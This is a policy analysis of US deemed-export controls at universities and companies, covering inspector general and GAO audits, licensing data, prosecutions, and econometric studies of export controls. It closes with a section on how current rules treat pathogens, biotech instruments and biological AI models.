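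The inspectors also had doubts about the exclusion. A Chinese graduate student could work on the dengue virus without a licence as long as the American researcher intended to publish, but the researcher could later decide not to. Some journals had begun to screen papers for dangerous details, but the inspectors thought this screening might come too late if someone from a country of concern had already worked on the project.

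The deemed-export rule was stricter than it had been ten years earlier. Before 1994, releasing technical data inside the United States counted as an export under the EAR only if the person releasing the data knew or intended that it would leave the country. BIS dropped that condition when companies asked for clearer wording. The inspectors tried to find out how the change came about, but BIS had very little information.

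BIS also did not visit licence holders to check whether they obeyed the conditions on their deemed-export licences, such as keeping an employee away from defence contracts. It told the inspectors that it lacked the resources.

The inspector general recommended that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decide who needed a licence based on country of birth, and change one word in its definition of "use". The inspector general also recommended correcting BIS's published guidance, which implied that a foreign student doing fundamental research could use any equipment in the laboratory. Senior BIS officials agreed about the definition, and BIS sought comment on all three recommendations in *Revision and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements* (2005).

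### One word and one fermenter

A fermenter is a tank for growing microorganisms. Because the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, the Commerce list covered the technology for using fermenters of 20 litres or more. Two of the nine universities had fermenters of 250 and 300 litres in facilities that were usually open to any student or employee.

The EAR defined "use" as "operation, installation (including on-site installation), maintenance (checking), repair, overhaul and refurbishing". The inspector general wanted to replace "and" with "or", so that any one of these activities would count as "use". A technician who showed a foreign graduate student how to run a 300-litre fermenter could then require a licence, if the student came from a country to which this technology needs one.

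| What the student learns | With "and" | With "or" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How to run the fermenter | No licence | Licence |
| How to run, check and repair it | No licence | Licence |
| All six activities in the definition | Licence | Licence |
| Only what is in a manual that the maker supplies freely with the machine | No licence | No licence |

The last row follows from the exclusion for published information. In guidance issued after the dispute, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that a manual counts as published if it comes with equipment sold to the public and the buyer may pass the manual on. The change to "or" would therefore have mattered most for know-how not in the manual, such as a laboratory's own modifications or a manufacturer's confidential service instructions.

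The inspector general reasonably objected to "and" because hardly anyone learns to do all six things to one machine, so a rule that requires all six will almost never apply to an individual. BIS replied that the requirement was deliberate. The definition dated from the Cold War, when the worry was that Soviet-bloc countries would copy Western machines, and only someone who knew how to do all six things would know enough to copy one.

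That reasoning applies better to machine tools than to fermenters. Someone who wants to grow a pathogen needs to know how to operate a fermenter, but not how to build one. The Australia Group, the countries that coordinate controls on chemical and biological weapons materials, may have reasoned this way. The inspectors found that two of the four international export-control groups joined the activities in their definition of "use" with "and", while the Australia Group and the missile group either used "or" or just listed the activities.

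### Why BIS withdrew the proposal

The inspector general objected that an Iranian who had become a Canadian citizen could see most controlled technology without a licence, while someone who came straight from Iran would first face a long screening process. A birthplace test would have removed this difference, but read literally, it would also have counted an Iranian citizen born in Canada as Canadian.

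Almost every comment on the birthplace test opposed it, according to the withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2006). Universities and companies said the test was unfair and might violate anti-discrimination laws. BIS concluded that a person's choice of citizenship was better evidence of loyalty than their birthplace.

The universities' main argument about the definition of "use" was cost. Phillips (2005) made it in *Comment letter on Department of Commerce recommendations on deemed export controls*, written for COGR, the association that had campaigned against ITAR. Several universities had told COGR that classifying their equipment and applying for licences would cost each of them up to $5 million at first, and millions more each year. Those with a lot of equipment expected to spend 40,000 to 60,000 hours on it, or 20 to 30 people's work for a year. Some thought nearly 6,000 people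 on a single campus might need licences, about six times the number of deemed-export applications that BIS handled in a year.

These figures describe a worst case, in which a university would have to check every instrument against every foreign student and researcher because anyone might walk into any laboratory. COGR conceded that its members could not estimate the number of licences precisely. BIS noted that the comments generally left out how many controlled instruments each organisation had, which is the figure that matters most. A campus with 70,000 instruments might have only a few dozen on the control list. Some companies told BIS that the change would make little difference to them because they already read "and" as "or".

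COGR's argument about proportion was more persuasive. Its *Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report* (2004) pointed out that shops sold some controlled equipment, such as satellite-navigation receivers, without these restrictions. A university might therefore have needed a licence to teach a foreign student to use a receiver that the student could buy without one.

BIS decided that "or" would impose a heavy licensing burden without a matching security benefit. Several commenters had pointed out that the inspector general cited no case of anyone illegally passing "use" technology to a foreign national. That is a fair criticism of the proposal, but the lack of cited cases is weak evidence that no such transfers happened, because the inspectors visited the universities to find out what officials knew about the rules and did not try to trace leaks.

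The Federation of American Scientists called the withdrawal a victory for academic researchers, but BIS had rejected the universities' broader argument. COGR had maintained that the exclusion must cover the process of doing research as well as its results, because the two could not be separated. In practice, universities were protected by the word "and" in the definition of "use" technology.

That protection has since narrowed. *Export Controls* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives a newer EAR definition of "technology". The definition lists "use", operation, installation, repair and the other activities separately, joined by "or", so an entry on the Commerce list can control instruction in a single activity if it names that activity. The entries for satellites that left the Munitions List in 2014 do this.

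### Two panels ask for fewer controls

After the withdrawal, the Commerce Department set up the Deemed Export Advisory Committee to review the whole rule. Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, chaired it, and its members came from universities, industry and the intelligence agencies. They heard 45 presentations, some of them classified. The committee's report, *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (December 2007), concluded that the rule "no longer effectively serves its intended purpose" and that the government should replace it.

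The committee reasoned that the United States no longer led in every field, so it had more to gain from sharing in new discoveries than from guarding old ones. Isolating its scientists would cut the country off from knowledge produced abroad. The committee thought the government should instead protect a few highly sensitive military technologies very well. The members thought the risk was real, and gave the example of terrorists using laboratory equipment to make toxins. But their conclusions rested on testimony and judgement, and they had no measure of how much technology the rule had kept in the country.

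Physics Today's *Deemed export controls expected to be eased* predicted quick results. By early February 2008 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had finished its review of the recommendations. Later that month, twelve business organisations led by the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC) sent a letter questioning whether the recommendations were practical (summarised in NFTC, 2008). In May BIS opened another round of consultation with *Commerce Department Seeks Public Comments on Refining Deemed Export Policy* (2008). BIS created a standing committee of outside experts on emerging technologies but never replaced the rule.

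The National Academies went further in January 2009 with *Beyond "Fortress America"*, the report of a committee led by Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, and John Hennessy, then president of Stanford. The committee argued that controls designed for the Cold War were harming security and the economy. It wanted the president to end controls on dual-use items freely available abroad, and to make every control expire unless an agency could justify keeping it. It also proposed a single office to receive licence applications, an independent panel to hear appeals, and faster visas for scientists.

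The Obama administration began a broad reform of export controls later that year. It moved many items, eventually including most satellites, from the Munitions List to the Commerce list. It also proposed a single licensing agency, but Congress never passed the law this required. The reforms that succeeded mostly moved items between lists. They left the deemed-export rule in place, and most controls still do not expire on their own.

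### What the auditors looked for

GAO has audited the controls at universities three times. It visited 13 universities for *Export Controls* (2006) and nine for *Export Controls* (2020). For its 2022 report, it interviewed officials at 15 field offices of the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI.

| Audit | Places visited or interviewed | Main gaps found | What the auditors reported about leaks |
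| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, 2004 | Nine universities | Officials did not know that teaching someone to use equipment could need a licence | No illegal transfer |
| GAO, 2006 | 13 universities | State and Commerce had not assessed the overall risk at universities | No violation, but an intelligence warning of significant losses |
| GAO, 2020 | Nine universities | Weak risk assessment, training, internal audits and compliance manuals at some universities | Officials' warnings that foreign states target campuses |
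| GAO, 2022 | 15 enforcement field offices | Agencies used one risk factor or none to choose which universities to visit | Intelligence agencies' warnings; some findings kept secret |

In 2006 the universities told GAO that almost all their research was fundamental. If a contract came with export controls, they sometimes turned it down, gave the work only to students who did not need a licence, or moved it to a separate laboratory off campus. State and Commerce officials were uneasy that universities with so many foreign students applied for so few licences. The low number could mean that universities were ignoring the rules, or that they had arranged their research so that the rules rarely applied. GAO recommended that the agencies compare data on foreign students with data on research to find where the risks were, but the State Department disagreed.

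GAO's 2020 audit was fairly favorable to universities, finding that seven of the nine it reviewed had policies and practices that generally matched the government's guidelines. GAO found as much fault with the government, because State and Commerce guidance did not deal well with fundamental research. The Defense Department admitted that some of its own officials had interpreted the rules inconsistently, which supports the universities' old complaint that officials caused some of the confusion. But GAO chose the nine from a list of 292 research universities without trying to make them representative, so the result doesn't show what share of universities comply nationally.

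By 2022 the Department of Homeland Security had ranked about 150 universities by risk, and the FBI had given its field offices guidance on which ones to visit first. Each agency relied on a single risk factor, and the Commerce Department had not identified any risk factors.

GAO's audits examined whether universities had suitable policies and whether agencies gave good advice and assessed risks, not how many leaks occurred. Policies are a poor measure of leaks, because a visitor can copy files at a university with an excellent compliance manual, and a university without one may have nothing worth stealing. In *GAO Warns of Possible University Export Control Violations*, the Federation of American Scientists found the severe tone of the 2006 report surprising, because GAO had not identified a single violation. That is a reasonable objection to the tone, but an audit of 13 universities' procedures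 would probably have missed violations even if they were common. The 2022 report is harder still to interpret, because GAO removed material that the agencies considered sensitive, including most of its findings on the difficulty of enforcing the rules on campuses.

### Licences, waiting times and refusals

The inspector general's figures for 2000 to 2003 are old, but they separate deemed exports from other exports.

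| Fiscal year | Deemed-export applications | Approved | Rejected | Returned without action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 968 | 866 | 3 | 99 |
| 2001 | 1,025 | 826 | 3 | 196 |
| 2002 | 706 | 592 | 4 | 110 |
| 2003 | 846 | 777 | 9 | 60 |

BIS rejected 19 of 3,545 applications in four years, or about 0.5%. It returned another 13% without a decision, which can happen when an application is incomplete or unnecessary, but some of these may effectively have been refusals. BIS approved only 78 of 107 applications for Iranian and Iraqi nationals. Because it rejected only 19 applications in total, at least 10 of the other 29 must have ended without a formal rejection.

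Deemed exports made up about 7% of all BIS applications in 2003. Four companies submitted more than 60% of the deemed-export applications, mostly for work on computers, electronics and telecommunications. About 85% were for people from countries of concern, which then included India and Israel as well as China, Russia and Iran. Only 79 applications involved the category that includes chemicals, microorganisms and toxins. The licensing system was therefore mainly a way for a few large technology companies to employ foreign engineers. Universities seldom applied, so the applications provide little information about them.

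The latest figures combine all types of licence. In calendar year 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in an average of 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. In fiscal 2023, it processed nearly 38,000 in an average of 38 days and approved 85%, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The average processing time rose by more than 60% between the two periods, while the number of applications processed fell by about a fifth.

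BIS says that 62 days is well under the 90-day legal benchmark, and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work in late 2025. In a July 2026 letter to the agency, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) put more of the blame on the Commerce Department's loss of about a fifth of its staff, and cited reports that BIS was holding some routine applications indefinitely. The shutdown cannot be the main cause, because the average had already reached 60 days in 2024. If the staff losses came after 2024, they may not be the main cause either.

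A deemed-export application could easily take longer than average. In 2004 the Departments of Defense, Energy and State reviewed every application, and the FBI checked the foreign national's name. A two-month wait takes up much of a semester for a student who cannot use an instrument until the licence arrives.

The controls may have an effect even when approval rates are high, because employers may not apply for people they expect BIS to refuse, and a licence can carry conditions. In *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General checked 76 of the 17,801 applications that BIS had approved for China over five years, and found that BIS had followed the rules on all 76. Even if 3% of approvals, or some 530 licences, were wrong, a simple random sample of that size would contain no errors about one time in ten. The audit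 also doesn't show that the controls work, because it covered only whether officers had followed the procedures and not what happened to the technology afterwards.

### The Roth case and recent penalties

The best-known prosecution of an American academic for deemed exports was under ITAR. John Reece Roth, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to steer small drones with plasma actuators, which ionise the air over a wing to control its flow. A Chinese and an Iranian graduate student had access to technical data from the project, and Roth took some of it on a trip to China in 2006. The university's export-control officer had warned him that the work was controlled.

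In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of exporting military data or services without a licence. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in January 2011. It held that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data were on the Munitions List.

That standard should reassure professors who feared prison for misunderstanding the rules, since an honest mistake is not a crime of this kind. Roth's work was also very different from ordinary campus science, because the Air Force was paying a company to develop military technology and the company had brought in the university. The case is evidence against relying on visas, since both students had entered the country lawfully. But prosecutors did not need to show that China or Iran had gained anything from the data, so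 the conviction does not establish that there was a military loss.

The Justice Department launched its China Initiative in 2018, partly to prosecute trade-secret theft and economic espionage. Critics quoted by GAO in 2022 said the department had charged most of the researchers it indicted with making false statements or hiding ties to Chinese institutions, not with theft or espionage. The department abandoned the initiative's framework in February 2022.

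BIS penalties have since grown, but universities pay very little of the total. In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 53 administrative cases and imposed $108 million in civil penalties. The cases highlighted in its annual report involve chipmaking equipment, chip-design software and computer servers. In 2024 BIS settled with Indiana University, without a fine, over unlicensed shipments abroad of genetically modified fruit flies that carried a gene for part of the toxin ricin. Such shipments are much easier to trace than a conversation in a laboratory.

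### Clauses that bar foreigners or publication

Universities often encounter restrictions in a contract before they encounter them in the regulations. A sponsor may forbid foreign nationals to take part or demand the right to approve papers. The Association of American Universities and COGR asked 20 universities to record such clauses over six months in 2003 and 2004, and the universities reported 138. The associations counted 180 when they repeated the survey in 2007 and 2008.

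The counts confirm that the clauses were common and that the problem persisted after BIS withdrew its proposal. The associations did not report what share of all contracts had such clauses, so the counts do not show just how common they were. Research budgets also grew over those years, so the increase may partly reflect a larger number of contracts. In 2006, GAO heard that government and industry officials were adding restrictive language more often, even for research that universities considered fundamental. The Federation of American Scientists criticised GAO for leaving this out of its recommendations.

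University officials told GAO that they tried to negotiate these clauses away. Doing so took some staff time and perhaps delayed the project, but if negotiations failed, the university had to give up the money or exclude some of its students. A count of clauses in draft contracts includes those that were later removed, so it overstates the number of projects that lost funding or excluded students.

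### Screening people or controlling what they learn

Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies say that foreign governments, especially China's, target American campuses. GAO wrote in 2022 that, according to the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, the Chinese government used some professors, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to collect intellectual property. A 2006 counterintelligence report to Congress said that a significant amount of protected technology left the country each year after Americans released it to foreign nationals in the United States.

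These agencies have access to evidence that universities lack, and several of them agree. But they have published few cases and no estimate of how much of the loss comes from universities. GAO's term for the problem, "sensitive technology transfers", also covers legal transfers and information that no export rule controls. Some officials told GAO that theft of uncontrolled technology was a growing concern. A stricter deemed-export rule would not address such theft.

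COGR argued in 2005 that the government already checks foreign researchers before giving them visas and can classify any research that is truly dangerous, so researchers who have been cleared should be free to do unclassified work. The 2007 advisory committee noted that other countries in the main export-control agreements managed without a deemed-export rule and relied largely on visas, intelligence and commercial secrecy.

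Some evidence suggests that licensing adds little to visa screening. The CIA stopped reviewing deemed-export applications in October 2001 because it had found so little derogatory information about the people named in them. BIS officers then searched a CIA database themselves, and by 2004 had found nothing. The FBI's name checks found some problems, though the inspector general did not report how many.

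Visas and classification still leave gaps. A visa officer judges the plans a person has on arrival, but a student may join a different project two years later. The government can classify only information it owns, produces or controls, which usually excludes a manufacturer's confidential drawings. The agencies have the better case on this narrow point, but their case for controlling routine instruction in laboratories is much weaker, because nobody has shown that it reveals anything a manual would not.

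The government took the universities' side even on advanced chips, one of the technologies it most wanted to protect. When BIS restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking technology to China in October 2022, it exempted deemed exports, so companies could keep sharing the newly controlled technology with Chinese employees in the United States without a licence. BIS officials told the inspector general that the security benefit of employing foreign talent outweighed the risk that some of those employees would unlawfully send technology to China. Public comments mostly supported the exemption, though companies with Chinese employees had an interest in it.

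The inspector general did not challenge that judgement in the 2024 report, but objected that BIS relied on companies to police themselves and had no programme for checking whether they did. BIS agreed to act and planned more outreach to the companies concerned. Twenty years earlier, inspectors had found the same lack of checks on employers that did hold deemed-export licences.

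## Studies with comparison groups

Almost none of the evidence on satellites or universities compares people affected by a rule with similar people who were not. Economists have recently made such comparisons for other export controls, mostly ones aimed at China.

### How the method works

The usual method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a new rule covers one kind of satellite part but not another, similar part. Exports of the covered part fall from $100 million a year to $70 million, while exports of the other part fall from $100 million to $90 million. The second fall is an estimate of what would have happened to the covered part anyway, so the estimated effect of the rule is the remaining $20 million:

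effect = (70 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −20

The calculation assumes that exports of the two parts would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which economists call "parallel trends". Nobody can test this assumption directly, but it is more believable if the two series moved together for several years before the rule. The rule must also not have affected the comparison group, and the study must include enough cases that one company's bad year cannot produce the result.

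A comparison group is not enough to show a rule's effect without figures from before the rule. Lohmeyer and colleagues wrote that American aerospace programmes had far fewer foreign students than other subjects, and blamed ITAR. ITAR may be the cause, but foreign students may already have avoided aerospace before the 1999 rule, because many aerospace jobs are in defence.

### Why satellites and deemed exports fit it badly

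The 1999 law changed the export rules for every American commercial satellite on the same day and for every destination, so none stayed under the old rules for comparison. Foreign satellites are a poor substitute because their makers gained the orders that American makers lost. If ten orders move from American companies to European ones, subtracting the European change from the American change gives an effect of 20 lost orders, twice the true number.

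Because there was only one date, the method would also count the other changes from around 2000 as effects of the rule. There were also too few manufacturers and contracts for one company's luck to average out. There were more parts makers, but trade statistics often put satellite parts in the same category as parts for other uses.

Deemed exports are even harder to study, because a conversation in a laboratory leaves no customs record. When BIS tightened the rule in 1994, the change applied to everyone at once, leaving no comparison group. In 2005, BIS proposed a stricter definition of "use" that would have allowed a clear before-and-after comparison, but it withdrew the proposal.

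There seems to be no published study that estimates the effect of either the 1999 or the 2014 change to satellite export controls against a comparison group. The closest is *Peers and Tiers and US High-Tech Export Controls* (Sundaram and Richardson, 2013), which studied exports in seven high-tech sectors from 1994 to 2004. It used a "gravity" model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. The United States exported less than predicted to countries it considered a high threat and more than predicted to a large group of trusted countries.

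The second result would be surprising if controls were driving allied customers away. But satellites are a small part of high-tech trade, and the study compared destinations, not satellites with other goods. An American satellite maker could have lost its European customers without much effect on these totals.

Sundaram and Richardson also found that America's traditional rivals sold more than predicted to the high-threat countries, which suggests that they enforced shared controls less strictly. Even so, the high-threat countries bought only about half the high-tech goods that the model predicted they would buy from the study's ten exporters. In a companion brief, *Sizing Up US Export Disincentives*, the economists estimated that security controls had reduced American high-tech exports by roughly 5% in the early 1990s and by slightly over 1% in the mid-to-late 2000s. These figures are averages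 over very broad industries, so a small industry could still have suffered large losses.

### Chinese firms after the 2007 rule

A 2007 rule gave economists a better comparison. In July 2006, BIS published draft controls on 77 product codes for goods that might help China's military. After public comments and a review, it dropped 18 codes and kept 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Its data cover about 10,000 firms between 2000 and 2013.

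Firms that had bought the controlled products saw their imports of them from the United States fall by 89.5% of their earlier average, relative to the comparison firms. Their imports of these products from the whole world fell by 55.4%, so other countries did not make up for the loss. The affected firms also did more research and applied for more patents. Liu and colleagues checked these results by matching each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, and by using a second method that needs complete records for every firm and so has a much smaller sample. "Yes" in the table means that the increase was still statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance).

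| Outcome | Estimated increase | Significant with matched firms? | Significant with the second method? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research spending | 49.1% | No | Yes |
| All patent applications | 41.3% | Yes | No |
| Applications related to controlled products | 65.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Other applications | 41.6% | Yes | No |
| Active inventors | 30.4% | Yes | Yes |

The evidence that patenting on controlled technologies increased is stronger than the evidence that research spending did, although the spending figure is more striking in a debate about national effort. The share of affected firms that did any research rose by only 3.6 percentage points. The study's measure of spending gives a lot of weight to firms that go from no research to some, so the 49.1% increase does not show how much spending rose at a typical firm.

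The Chinese companies that supplied the affected firms also applied for 361% more patents related to the controlled products, but from a very low base. Applications rose by about 0.07 per supplier per year, from roughly one for every 50 suppliers to one for every 11. The economists had to identify suppliers from tax invoices for 2014, seven years after the rule. A company that had succeeded in making a substitute by then was more likely to be a supplier, which could exaggerate the effect.

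The study's main weakness is that BIS did not choose the 18 dropped products at random. It considered each product's military usefulness, how much of it the United States exported, and whether other countries sold it. Chinese industrial policy might have favoured the militarily useful technologies after 2007 even without the American rule. Research and patenting followed similar paths in the two groups of firms before 2007, which makes the comparison more credible but does not rule out the effect of a policy that began at about the same time.

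The fall in imports also suggests overcompliance. Exporters needed a licence only if they knew, or should have known, that a product was for military use. According to Liu and colleagues, many exporters could not work out their customers' ties to the military and avoided any sale that might bring legal trouble.

These results support critics who say that controls encourage the target country to develop its own technology, but they do not show that the controls failed. The affected firms lost most of their American supply, and their sales fell by 3.4% relative to the comparison firms. More patents do not necessarily mean that China could make equally good products, and the economists leave open whether the extra innovation lasted or raised productivity.

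### Chinese firms on the Entity List

BIS also controls exports by customer. Its Entity List names foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence, and BIS refuses licences by default for most Chinese firms on the list. Because BIS adds firms in different years, economists can compare listed firms with firms not yet listed, and a single bad year for the Chinese economy is less likely to distort the result.

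*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 to compare 149 listed firms with unlisted firms in the same industries, giving more weight to unlisted firms that resembled the listed ones before listing. Over the five years after listing, revenue was on average 58% lower than it would otherwise have been, total assets were 36% lower and employment was 33% lower. The study found no significant effect on profit or on the solvency ratio, which measures whether a firm can meet its long-term debts.

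These are very large effects, but the 149 firms were only 12% of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list. The economists left out firms without at least three years of accounts after listing, so the study cannot show how many listed firms closed. That choice partly explains why they found no effect on solvency, because firms that went bankrupt soon after listing would not be in the sample.

A listed firm might also move its business to a new company that is not on the list. The listed firm's accounts would then show a collapse in revenue even if the same engineers were making the same products at the new company. Albertson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot detect this in their data. BIS also did not choose firms at random, and the reason it listed a firm, such as work for the Chinese military, could itself affect the firm's later sales.

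It is also unclear why an export control, which restricts what a firm can buy, would cut the firm's sales by more than half. The economists suggest that the firm's products may get worse without American components, that it may be unable to fill orders, or that customers may avoid a listed firm. Only the first two would mean the control had denied the firm technology. As its authors point out, the study measures the firms' finances, not whether American technology reached China.

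*Technological Decoupling Between the U.S. and China* (Deseatnicov, Fukao and colleagues, 2024) seems to conflict with both studies. It compared monthly American exports of controlled and uncontrolled products to China and 230 other destinations between 2017 and 2021, and found no sign that tighter controls had reduced exports to China. One explanation is that a sale blocked to a listed firm can go to an unlisted one.

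A bigger reason for caution is that the codes in trade statistics do not match the codes in export-control rules. Deseatnicov and colleagues linked the two in six ways, partly by hand and partly with language-processing software. "Controlled" products made up between 18% and 43% of American exports, depending on the method, but only about 0.4% of American exports left under a BIS licence in 2022. If most of the goods in the "controlled" group did not need a licence, even a large effect on the few that did would be hard to detect. A study of satellite parts based on ordinary trade statistics would have the same problem.

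### Costs to American companies

Two recent studies estimate what controls cost the exporting country, which is closer to the dispute about satellites. *Securing Technological Leadership?*, by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, compares American suppliers of BIS-restricted Chinese firms with similar American companies. The suppliers stopped selling to the Chinese customers, as BIS intended, but struggled to find new ones at home or in friendly countries. Their combined market value fell by $130 billion, which reflects the losses investors expected rather than a count of lost sales.

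*Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead*, a reply published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, accepts that controls reduce companies' sales but treats the companies' position relative to foreign rivals as more important. On this view, a control works if rivals cannot make the sales that the companies lose. The 1999 satellite rule does badly by that standard because European manufacturers were free to serve the customers that American companies lost.

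*CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper by Basker and Kamal, examines the 2014 US restrictions on exports to Russia. Affected companies became less likely to export the restricted goods to Russia. They also exported less of their other products and less to other countries, and had lower average payrolls. This is some of the best evidence that a control can harm a company's wider business, a harm that satellite makers had long described but could not demonstrate. The size of the harm may differ under ITAR, though, because ITAR mostly slowed sales to allies, while the restrictions on Russia ended some sales altogether.

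### Investigations of scientists with ties to China

For university research, the best comparisons come from investigations rather than export licensing. In 2018, the first year of the China Initiative, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, began investigating whether scientists it funded had hidden foreign jobs or money. Neither programme required biologists to get a licence before working with colleagues in China, but both made such collaboration look riskier.

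*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (2024), by Jia, Roberts and colleagues, used the publication records of more than 113,000 scientists in the United States from 2010 to 2021 to compare those who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the investigations began, scientists with collaborators in China became less productive relative to the others, especially when the measure of productivity took account of the papers' impact. The gap was larger in fields that had received more NIH money.

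The pattern across fields is what one would expect if the NIH investigations were responsible. But the China Initiative, visa restrictions and the pandemic also made work with China harder in those years, and the comparison cannot fully separate their effects from those of the investigations. The study is good evidence that official scrutiny can reduce the output of scientists who were never accused of anything, because the investigations reached only a small fraction of the people in the sample. It does not estimate the effect of a licence requirement. With a licence, a scientist at least knows which work is allowed, which might reduce the fear, but licensing also adds a delay that the investigations did not.

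*Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026) projects that a complete cut-off from foreign science would reduce the productivity of American innovation by 48% across 11 critical technologies. The projection is based on past patent citations and describes a situation far more extreme than any export control, so it provides little evidence about the effect of licensing a particular dataset or instrument.

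### A study that could settle the satellite question

A good study would follow satellite parts instead of whole satellites, because there are many more parts. It would compare the parts that moved between export control lists in 1999 and 2014 with similar products that did not.

| | 1999 | 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parts that moved | Satellite parts, from Commerce to State | Satellite parts, from State to Commerce |
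| Comparison parts | Similar electronics for civil aircraft, which stayed with Commerce | Space parts that stayed on the Munitions List |
| Expected result if ITAR reduced sales | Sales to allies fall relative to the comparison parts | Sales to allies rise relative to the comparison parts |

If sales fell after the first rule change and recovered after the second, few explanations other than the rules would fit. The telecommunications crash might explain a fall around 2000, but not a rise in 2014 confined to the parts that moved. A fall without a recovery would be harder to interpret, because the harm could outlast the rule. A European company that had paid to redesign its satellites without an American star tracker would have little reason to switch back.

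Sales to China should be left out, because the 2014 reform kept them banned. The comparison for 2014 would also need care, because the technologies that stayed on the Munitions List did so for being the most sensitive. In its survey report that year, BIS listed 16 critical technologies that would remain there. Parts just above and just below the performance limits in the new rules would be more alike than parts chosen from the whole list.

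Much of the data needed to study the 2014 change exists. BIS has published export and licensing statistics for each group of items that has left the Munitions List since 2013. BIS's *Fourth Rule of USML to CCL Regulatory Change* (2021) puts exports of the transferred satellite items at $10.5 billion between June 2014 and June 2021, of which 63% still needed a licence. These figures start when the items moved, so they don't cover the period before the change. The export records that Basker and Kamal used may help, since they include export-control classifications and go back to at least 2010. For the 1999 change, researchers would probably need the order books of parts makers or the parts lists of European satellites.

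A similar study could test the effect on universities by comparing scientists who build spacecraft instruments with astronomers who use ground-based telescopes. It would count each group's papers with foreign co-authors before and after 1999. Another test could use the 2002 exemption, which covered French colleagues but not Indian ones. If ITAR was the obstacle, collaboration on space instruments should have recovered more with the French colleagues.

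None of this would measure the effect on security. To do that, researchers would need to know whether China's progress in the technologies the 1999 rule kept from it slowed relative to its progress in technologies it could still buy. Patents and launch records could give a rough answer, but the best evidence on military satellites is probably classified.

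## Existing and proposed controls on biological AI models and sequence data

US export controls already cover dangerous pathogens, the genes that make them dangerous, and some of the machines and know-how for working with them. No current US export rule appears to name biological AI models. The government's one control on model weights, in the AI Diffusion Rule, targeted very large AI systems of any kind. The government never enforced that rule and has since rescinded it. Most sequence data are also outside the controls because scientists have published them.

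### What the control lists cover

The Commerce list names dozens of viruses, bacteria and toxins, while the Munitions List covers only biological agents developed or modified as weapons. Most of the Commerce entries follow the Australia Group's lists, so German and Japanese laboratories face similar controls to American ones, whereas European satellite makers faced nothing comparable to the 1999 American rule.

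The Commerce list also covers genetic elements, such as a piece of DNA that carries the gene for a listed toxin, which is why BIS could bring its case over Indiana University's fruit flies. Genetic elements are physical, so a text file that spells out the same gene does not qualify, but the file might count as controlled "technology" if it is unpublished and needed to produce a listed item. Unpublished know-how for producing listed pathogens is controlled in the same way, as in Bloomfield and colleagues' Nipah virus example.

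When a control list identifies pathogens by name, it can be unclear whether the list covers a new one. Taxonomists put SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, in the same species as the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak, which was already on control lists. Millett and Rutten (2020), in *COVID-19, SARS-CoV-2, and Export Controls*, examined whether the controls applied to the new virus and concluded that listing pathogens by taxonomy and genetics creates unnecessary ambiguity. They suggested lists based on sequence, disease or function instead. A list based on function would suit AI-designed biology better, because a model can propose a protein that belongs to no named organism. But an exporter would then have to predict what a sequence does, which is much harder than looking up a name.

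In 2021 BIS began controlling exports of software for DNA synthesisers and assemblers, machines that make genetic material to order. According to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the control covers software that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. The Australia Group had agreed on the control that August, which BIS said let American companies compete on equal terms. An AI model that only proposes sequences, without running a machine, probably falls outside this control.

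The most recent addition came in January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put much stricter controls on two kinds of laboratory instrument. One measures many features of individual cells at high speed and can sort them. The other is a type of mass spectrometer designed for studying an organism's proteins. BIS explained in *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025) that these instruments produce large biological datasets, and that biotechnology combined with AI and biological design tools could strengthen the militaries of countries of concern. It mentioned evidence that "certain countries" were pursuing this, but did not describe the evidence or name the countries.

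WilmerHale's *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (2025) reports that exporters need a licence for every destination except a group of close allies, and that BIS presumes it will refuse applications for countries such as China. Approved medical devices are exempt. The rule also covers technology for developing or producing the instruments, but not for operating them. A Chinese graduate student at an American university can therefore learn to run a controlled cell sorter without a licence, so BIS avoided repeating the 2005 dispute over the word "use".

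BIS controlled the machines that make the data but not the data itself. The table shows how the rules would treat different things an American laboratory might send to a colleague abroad.

| What the laboratory sends | Does a specific US export control apply? |
| --- | --- |
| A sample of a listed virus | Yes |
| DNA that carries the gene for a listed toxin | Yes |
| Unpublished instructions for producing a listed virus | Yes |
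| Software that lets a DNA synthesiser design and build genetic elements | Yes, since 2021 |
| A high-end cell sorter | Yes, since January 2025, except to close allies |
| Unpublished measurements made with that cell sorter | Usually not, unless someone needs them to make a listed item |
| A virus genome from a public database | No |
| The weights of a biological AI model that anyone can download | No |
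| The unpublished weights of a biological AI model | No entry names them, but general rules may apply |

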